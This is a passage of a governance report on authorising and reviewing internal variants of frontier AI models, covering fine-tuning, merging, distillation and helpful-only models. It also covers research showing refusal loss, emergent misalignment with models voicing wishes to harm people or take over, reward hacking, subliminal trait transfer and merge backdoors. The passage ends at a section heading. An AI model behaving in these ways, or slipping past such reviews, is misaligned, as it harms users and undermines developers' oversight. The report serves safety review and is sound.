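# Authorization and change control for new internal variants of frontier AI models

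## How internal model variants are made, and what change control means

A large language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers in a file, and the software that runs them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, produce these weights through pretraining, a long first stage of training on text. They then make many variants from the pretrained model for their own purposes. They train it further, weaken its refusals for a safety test, average its weights with those of a related model, or train a smaller model on its answers. Many of these variants never reach customers.

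Change control is the procedure by which an organisation requests, reviews, approves, records and, if necessary, reverses a change to something it depends on. Banks, medical device makers, nuclear plants and software companies all use versions of it. No public proposal appears to set out a complete procedure for frontier developers' internal models. The existing material is scattered across statutes, companies' own policies and suggestions in governance papers.

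In this report, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A variant is a model that a developer makes from an existing checkpoint by training it further, merging it with another, distilling it or changing its safeguards.

### One checkpoint, several descendants

Frontier companies publish little about their internal variants, so the best-documented family is one of smaller models. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints behind a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They pretrained base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) and made every other model in the family from them.

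**The product model.** A base checkpoint continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or by reinforcement learning, turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained first on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. One such recipe produced Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another recipe on the same base produced Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. At the frontier, a single base may last for several product generations. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o.

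Commercial developers also add safeguards to limit harmful use or behaviour. Some, such as refusals, are trained into the weights. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that replaces flat refusals with answers that give as much help as safety permits. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring, sit outside the weights, and a developer can change them without any training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 presents the two as configurations of one model. Fable 5, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5, which goes to a small number of trusted partners. A procedure that checks only for new weights would miss this kind of change.

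A **helpful-only model** is a variant trained to comply with requests, without the usual trained refusals. Developers use it to measure what a model can do when refusals would otherwise get in the way. They start from a checkpoint of the model under test and either leave out the harmlessness training or remove its effects. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports a test on harmful influence campaigns in which the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so testing it alone would have left the capability unknown. One release can have several helpful-only variants. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple helpful-only snapshots from different points in training alongside the release candidate.

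Developers fine-tune some variants to answer a research question. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the base model, with no other fine-tuning first, to study how pretraining data affects the results of this training. The resulting RL-Zero models cover mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a comparable experiment by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek trained a variant named Speciale only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers, to find out what extended reasoning would add.

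**The merged model.** Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without a full training run. In the plainest version the developer takes a weighted average, number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_n\theta_n, \qquad \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n = 1$$

Here each θ is the full set of weights of one parent and each α is its share. The parents must have the same architecture. Developers usually merge models to get a steadier one with almost no extra compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints, with larger shares for the more recent ones, and reports that the average was consistently stronger than any of the six. A gain is not guaranteed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged checkpoints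 with the one already selected and does not treat merging as a decisive source of capability. The parents can also come from different training runs. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports merges across three runs, one with reshuffled data and one with altered training settings, followed by fine-tuning of the merged model.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student acquires the teacher's behaviour. Developers usually do this because a small model costs less to run. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) examines a case in which a student with 8 billion parameters was trained on 800,000 samples from a teacher with 685 billion parameters.

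Developers also use distillation to bring several specialists together in one model. For DeepSeek-V3.2 they fine-tuned separate specialists from one base checkpoint, in domains such as mathematics, programming and agentic search, and used them to produce training data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more direct method. The student writes its own answers, and training moves the probabilities it assigns to each next word towards those of the teachers. The quantity to minimise is

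$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where π_θ is the student, each π_E is a specialist, w is the importance of that specialist, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for a single student. *Motif 3* (2026) reports the same pattern with seven, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) treats it as a general recipe: branch specialists from one checkpoint, train each for one capability, and distil them back into a model of the original size. An internal specialist that no customer ever uses can therefore shape the product.

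Merging and distillation are already becoming harder to tell apart. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, for specialist models with a common base, a developer can compute the fused weights layer by layer as a least-squares problem. The method only requires running each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers. The result resembles distillation but involves no training run, so a rule based on training compute would not cover it.

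### What a variant costs

Most of these changes take far less compute than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base for about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, or roughly 1.04 million GPU-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for a smaller project, with about 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining.

Distillation can be compared with pretraining by counting arithmetic operations. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one), and training takes about 6. For an estimated 600 million tokens, generating the text with the 685-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and training the 8-billion-parameter student on it takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁹. By the same estimate, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

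| Change | Compute | Compared with pretraining | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised fine-tuning run, 32B model | 256 GPUs for 36 hours | about 0.9% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Extended reinforcement learning, 32B model | 224 GPUs for 21 days | about 11% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| All post-training of one model | about 4,000 GPU-hours | about 1.7% | *EngGPT2* |
| All post-training of one model | budget given as a share only | over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
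| Distillation into an 8B student | 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations | about 0.3% of pretraining a 7B model | *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* |
| Average of six checkpoints | no further training | negligible | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

A helpful-only model is also a fine-tune, or a fine-tune with one ingredient left out, so the compute it needs should fall in the same range. The 11 percent in the table would be smaller if counted in operations instead of GPU-hours, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, and a GPU runs well below its peak speed while doing that. In a 2026 analysis of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at 15 to 35 percent of peak for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning.

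At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, one supervised fine-tuning run on their larger model costs about $18,000, compared with about $2.1 million for the base model. Frontier models cost far more, but if the ratio is similar, a single team can make a variant with its ordinary compute allocation. Budget approval gives senior management a say over pretraining but very little over what happens afterwards.

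### Creation, access and promotion

Rules for internal models often treat three events as one: creation, access and promotion. Creation is when a variant first exists, either as new weights or as a new configuration of old ones. Access begins when people or other AI systems get permission to query the variant or copy its weights. Promotion moves a variant from an experiment into regular use by staff or other AI systems. These events may be months apart, and most variants never get past creation. For example, Ettinger and colleagues tested four candidate learning rates side by side for one stage of fine-tuning, and a developer keeps few of the models that such sweeps produce.

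Internal deployment overlaps with both access and promotion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for "access and/or usage" exclusively for the developing organisation. Under that definition, giving ten researchers a login counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition but adds that the system must be functioning, performing tasks and generating value, which excludes tools still under development. A duty to test "before internal deployment" would therefore apply at access under the first definition and closer to promotion under the second.

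Neither reading covers the creation of a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version available internally, which it had not done for any earlier model. That review controlled access to a model that already existed, but some of the risk starts earlier. METR, which evaluates frontier models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that someone can steal weights as soon as they exist, and that an AI agent could misbehave during training. The main concern here is therefore who approves the creation of a model. Promotion matters where a developer permits an experiment on the understanding that someone will review the model again before staff rely on it. This second review is easy to miss because, as Kwon and Casper observe, internal systems fork without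 natural checkpoints.

### Change control in an ordinary software team

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at an online shop wants to change the code that calculates sales tax.

1. **Request.** She files a ticket that states what will change, why, which other services depend on the code, and how to undo the change.
2. **Review.** A colleague who did not write the code reads the altered lines and finds a rounding error, which she corrects.
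3. **Test.** Automated tests run on a copy of the shop. They check the new calculation, and they also check that everything that worked before still works, a practice known as regression testing.
4. **Approval.** The manager responsible for payments signs off. Sign-off is recorded approval by a named person or body with authority to refuse. The engineer cannot approve her own change or put it into use alone, an arrangement that auditors call separation of duties.
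5. **Record.** The release system stores the version number, the ticket, the test results, the names and the time.
6. **Rollback.** The next morning, orders from one region show wrong totals. The engineer on duty looks up the previous version in the record and restores it within minutes.

The same sequence applies imperfectly to a model variant, because nobody can read a change in billions of weights and say what it will do, as a reviewer might with forty changed lines of code. Reviewers have to examine the training data and recipe instead, and rely more on testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist covering whether developers evaluated safety after distillation or preference tuning, compared the result with the base model, and ran regression tests for lost safety. The proposal concerns published models,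 but the checklist applies equally to internal ones.

Rollback is also weaker. A developer can put the old checkpoint back into service in minutes, but the withdrawn weights can still be stolen until someone deletes every copy. If the variant was used as a teacher for other models before it was withdrawn, restoring the old checkpoint does not remove what those models learned from it.

### The harms that the rules address

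The most ordinary danger is that a variant loses safeguards by accident. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a product model on the company's own code so that it can answer questions about internal tools. She doesn't intend to change what the model refuses, but its refusals depend on the weights she is altering. If the new model complies with requests that its parent refused, and the team tests only its coding, nobody finds out. Safeguards can also be lost without training, when someone copies a configuration and leaves out a classifier. The obvious remedy is to repeat the parent's safety tests on the variant.

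Tests do much less against deliberate misuse by an insider, who may want a model that fails them. METR warns that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that a test just before public release comes too late to stop them. Kwon and Casper add that internal users sometimes have access to a system's configuration, so someone with the right permissions could rewrite its instructions and direct it towards harmful goals. Someone who can also start a fine-tuning job could make a private helpful-only model, and because the job would cost one percent or less of what pretraining costs, it might pass for another experiment. The useful controls against such misuse are a second person's approval before the job starts and a record that the insider cannot edit.

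An unreviewed model can also gain wide internal use without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a research fine-tune turns out to be good at finding bugs, a colleague asks for access, and another team connects it to a tool that runs every night. Kwon and Casper write that by then such a system may be able to read proprietary code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues worry most about a company unknowingly handing AI research to a model that covertly pursues its own goals. METR asks developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. To apply that advice, a company needs to define promotion by observable facts, such as how many people use a variant and which permissions it has, because in a case like the bug-finding model nobody would file a promotion request.

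## How fine-tuning, merging and distillation change a model's behaviour

A company that makes many variants cannot examine all of them equally closely, so it needs a way to pick out the changes that deserve a full review, preferably before work on them starts. Experiments give little support to the two obvious criteria, which are the size of the change (the compute or data it takes, or the number of weights it alters) and its stated purpose. Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than those at the frontier.

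### Loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, two common collections of everyday instructions and answers, for one pass each. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection for models that handle images. Before and after each run, they gave the model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

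| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The purpose of these runs would not have alerted a reviewer. The losses were also uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weaker than other categories, so a spot check in one category could miss the problem. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so two jobs with the same data and purpose can have different effects.

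A test of 330 requests can reliably detect only large increases in harmful answers. Fine-tuning the Llama model on Alpaca raised the number of harmful answers from 1 (0.3 percent) to 53 (16.1 percent), but an increase from one in the parent to three in a variant could easily be chance.

Both models are old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more studies in which ordinary instruction data weakened refusals. One explanation it cites is that refusals depend largely on the first few tokens of an answer and on a sparse set of weights, which unrelated training can disturb.

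Estimates of how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a finding that it raises harmful response rates by 6.51 percent in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that it raised the success rate of attempts to get around audio models' refusals from single digits to as high as 87 percent. The 87 percent figure comes from specially selected harmless recordings, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical fine-tuning job.

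Fine-tuning can make a model choose harmful actions more often without changing how often it refuses harmful requests, so a reviewer who reruns only the refusal tests can miss the change. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on neutral scenarios as a control, and another on 22 scenarios towards accepting harm to people for the sake of a goal. Both copies complied with 5.5 percent of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 4.5 percent before training, a difference within chance. But in a separate test, where the model acts as an agent and must choose between its objective and someone's safety, the second copy's share of safe choices fell from 50.6 to 24.9 percent.

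### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model said it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known figure, about 20 percent misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

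Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a larger version of the experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and trained a copy of each on secure code for comparison. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both of two runs with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Three others did so in only one run. For example, the gap between the insecure and secure copies of Llama-3.1-70B was a non-significant 0.99 points with one seed and a significant 2.06 points with the other.

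Approving a training recipe therefore does not cover every model it produces. The stopping point also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no misalignment up to step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. A reviewer needs test results for the exact checkpoint people will use.

Larger models were more susceptible. The correlation between parameter count and severity was 0.67, and only models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect consistently. A company that tests a fine-tuning recipe on a small model first may see no problem and then damage the large one. However, models below 200 billion parameters can also become misaligned when trained on other kinds of data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on the same test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing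 Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B went from giving no misaligned answers to giving them 40.7 percent of the time after training on risky financial data.

The number of altered weights is no better as a guide. Many of these experiments used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter to add to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the result is

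$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and α sets the strength of the change. The rank $r$ determines the adapter's size, because training adjusts $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. With $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.05 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments that produced broad misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1. A rule that exempts small adapters would miss such a change, and so would a legal threshold based on compute.

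The training data need not look harmful either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which models became broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result from production training pipelines, where filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the later misalignment. These cases are closer to a frontier developer's ordinary work than training on insecure code is. An engineer who uses reinforcement learning to improve a coding model could cause the same problem with a badly written scoring test.

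Askin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad answers from one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation) at a time. Misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. A model trained on bad medical advice will therefore tend to give bad financial advice more often than it writes bad medical summaries. A reviewer who chose tests only by the subject of the training data would miss much of this spread.

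Researchers still disagree about the cause, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats as an open question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the behaviour to particular directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. Reliable predictions of this kind would let a reviewer assess a fine-tuning job before it runs, but nobody has shown that they can replace testing the finished variant.

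### What a student inherits from its teacher

For distillation, a reviewer might read the training data and approve the job if the data look harmless. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), showed that this is not enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their procedure:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, through its instructions or through fine-tuning.
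2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, for example to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on those answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example what its favourite animal is.

The student can pick up the preference even though the numbers contain no reference to an animal. Askin and colleagues describe a more serious result from the same work, in which students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the original finding was that the transfer works as long as teacher and student share a base model. Models inside a company often do, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 and its specialists.

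Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can transfer from a teacher model to a student without a shared base, but far more weakly than with one. Their main comparison used models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain in probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of pretraining data, 19 percent did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

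The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full fine-tuning, though only in a very small model. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, students that Nief and colleagues trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with that prompt. With an empty prompt the figure was 12.9 percent, close to the 8.9 percent before training. This fragility makes the channel unreliable, but it also makes the trait easy to miss, so a company should test a student under the system prompt it will have in deployment.

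More ordinary kinds of distillation also transfer misalignment. Askin and colleagues made misaligned teachers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used them to train fresh copies of the same model on harmless prompts. On average, 83.3 percent of the teachers' answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7 percent of the original model's. The table gives the students' averages.

| How the student learned | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
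|---|---|---|
| It imitated the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| It matched the teacher's word probabilities on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| It wrote its own answers and the teacher scored them | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The last method closely resembles the one that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4. The student never trains on text from the teacher, so there is no teacher-written dataset for a reviewer to inspect. Filtering out the student's misaligned answers during training left the final misalignment rate about the same. When the researchers varied the teacher and the data separately, they found that the teacher determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment affected most, while the data affected how much of it transferred. Mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment than everyday prompts did, but still far more than zero.

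These students shared a starting model with their teachers, but Tang and Yen tested students whose base models differed from their teachers'. They had harm-accepting and harm-avoiding copies of Qwen3-32B answer ordinary science and reasoning questions, and trained the students on only the correct answers. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher made the safe choice in about 59 percent of agent scenarios, compared with 31 percent for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were about 52 and 28 percent. Students of the two teachers showed no consistent difference in tests of refusal.

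The signal was hard to see in the text. The teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2 percent of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding those positions from training narrowed the gap between students but did not close it, and neither did having another model rewrite the answers. The effect was weaker in students whose teachers were built on a Mistral model, and the Granite students in that group hardly differed.

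A review of a distilled model therefore has to include its teachers, even when the data are correct and harmless and the base models differ. If a company later discovers a fault in a teacher, it needs a lineage record of each variant's parents, data and training steps to identify which students to retest. Those tests should cover more than the known fault, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Even a sound teacher does not guarantee a safe student. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can itself erode a student's refusals, although all of its experiments used adapters.

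### Safety after merging

A reviewer cannot judge how a merge will affect a model's behaviour from the compute it used, or from task scores alone. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, evaluated several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), their central result was that one misaligned parent dominated the merged model's safety behaviour, while scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

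Merges of safe parents can remain safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested merges of all ten possible pairs of five task-specific Llama 2 models, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. As a control, the merged models were given plainly worded harmful requests, and their average rate of compliance was zero at both sizes. This is good evidence against assuming that every merge does damage, but it comes from old models and a fixed list of requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier work on safety-aware merging, which mostly used fixed tests on a narrow range of models or skills. It also notes that merging can improve safety.

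Good test results for the parent models do not show that the merged model is safe. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that harmless components may produce unexpected vulnerabilities when combined. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that developers must test for hidden behaviour both before and after a merge.

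A capability test alone can miss a change in a model's safety behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested merges of the assistant versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, at 60 to 62 percent for Qwen. The merged models had lost some of the training that restrained their output, but they had not gained dangerous knowledge.

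According to the same work, such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That argument does not apply to a frontier company that keeps its base model private. Staff with access to the merged model may have no access to the base, so the merge could give them a less restrained model than they had before.

### Repairs and their limits

Much of this damage can be avoided or reversed with little loss of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein examined the seven runs in which open models had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In five, stopping training earlier would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the gain on the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave them no access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent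 of the task performance.

The amount of training within a run matters, but no single amount was safe for every model. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. Early stopping also worked poorly for medical advice, where misalignment appeared before the models had learned most of the task.

Further training can also repair a misaligned model. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers, almost any combination of subject and task brought the misalignment close to zero. Merging is another option. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* describes a way to merge Llama 3 models for medicine and finance with safety-trained weights, which substantially improved their safety with little or no loss of specialist skill.

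Other repairs were incomplete. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8 percent to 19.7 percent at best, still above the model's original 5.5 percent. Steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs, lowered the misaligned rate of the Llama-3.3-70B model trained on financial data from 40.7 to 20.8 percent at best. Tang and Yen further trained the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher on pairs of better and worse answers. Its share of safe choices rose from 31 to 39 percent, but a student of the unaltered teacher reached 52 percent after the same training.

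A repair can even make a model less safe. When Tang and Yen trained the same student on sample answers meant to make it safer, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 20.5 to 60 percent, and its rate of safe choices in the agent scenarios fell to about 3 percent. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation meant to make models more resistant to misuse in several languages also made the students less safe. A company that exempted safety improvements from review would have let both changes through. A repair produces a new variant, which needs its own tests.

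*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* suggests a suitable design for such tests. It measures how each fine-tuned model differs from its starting model across eight kinds of misbehaviour, and also reports capability, coherence and refusals. It then compares each fine-tune with a matched one on harmless data, which helps to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The comparison with the starting model matters most when a company is deciding whether staff can use a variant. The matched fine-tune requires an extra training run, so the company could reserve it for cases where the first comparison shows a problem and the team needs to find the cause.

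These experiments give the hypothetical engineer who fine-tunes a product model on her company's code no reason to skip the safety tests. She would run the parent's refusal tests in every category, and scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and has to weigh its task against harm to someone. She would test the checkpoint she intends to release, with the internal tool's system prompt. If she later trained that checkpoint for another hundred steps, she would have to run the tests again.

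## When the law requires a modified model to be assessed again

There are good technical reasons to test an approved model again after training it for another hundred steps, but whether the law requires it depends mostly on documents that the developer writes itself. The main rules, from the European Union, California and New York, require developers to assess risks and report on them, but largely let developers judge when a modification is big enough to require a new assessment.

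In the EU, the AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part on systemic risk. In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates developers of "frontier models". New York lawmakers rewrote the state's RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), and it now follows SB 53 closely.

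| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Models with systemic risk |
| Commission guidelines | Not binding, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement | General-purpose models |
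| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. It has had little time to clarify through enforcement which modifications require a new assessment, so the wording of the rules is the main guide for now.

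### The EU treats a developer's variants as one model

Under the guidelines, a developer that fine-tunes its own model has not made a new one. The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to distinguish one model from another, so it defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

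This broad definition brings many internal variants under the Act. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. This duty covers an internal fine-tune of a released model without anyone having to show that the fine-tune is a new model. But because it never counts as a new model, creating it does not automatically start a new assessment, so someone at the company has to notice that the risk has changed.

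Some variants do not fit the definition well. A merge of checkpoints from separate pretraining runs has more than one starting point, and a distilled student may have had its own pretraining run. The guidelines mention both techniques but do not specify which lifecycle such a model belongs to.

It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that never leave the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act would probably cover an internal model that runs part of a service for customers, but probably not a fine-tune that three researchers query. Kwon and Casper argue for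 wider coverage because the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. They note that key boundaries remain untested.

### What triggers a new assessment under the Code

The Code has two levels of assessment. Under Measure 1.2, companies that have signed it run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, compute used to run the model, or the model's tools and permissions. It chooses the points itself and justifies them in its Safety and Security Framework.

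A full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that the model creates.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria that it set in advance.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or security measures and starts again from the first step.

The company must complete this process before placing a model on the market. It must repeat the process when the conditions in Measure 7.6 apply, but it can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still valid.

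Measure 7.6 covers the Model Report, which a company sends to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or permissions, for instance through further training or access to more tools. They also include a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

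These triggers suit internal variants better than a measure of compute would. They cover a fine-tune that changes a model's behaviour without adding skill, as well as promotion, even if the weights stay the same. The Code's definition of a model includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A helpful-only copy of the company's best model therefore counts even if only a small team can use it.

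The deadlines are stricter for released models. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment before making the change available on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for an update, so a variant could be in internal use for a while before the assessment is complete. A separate rule, Measure 4.2, allows the company to continue developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, but does not require a new decision for each variant.

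A company must also update the report on its most capable released models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed since the last report or another exception applies. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the company's general Framework, because a company has to send a detailed Model Report only for models it places on the market.

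### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

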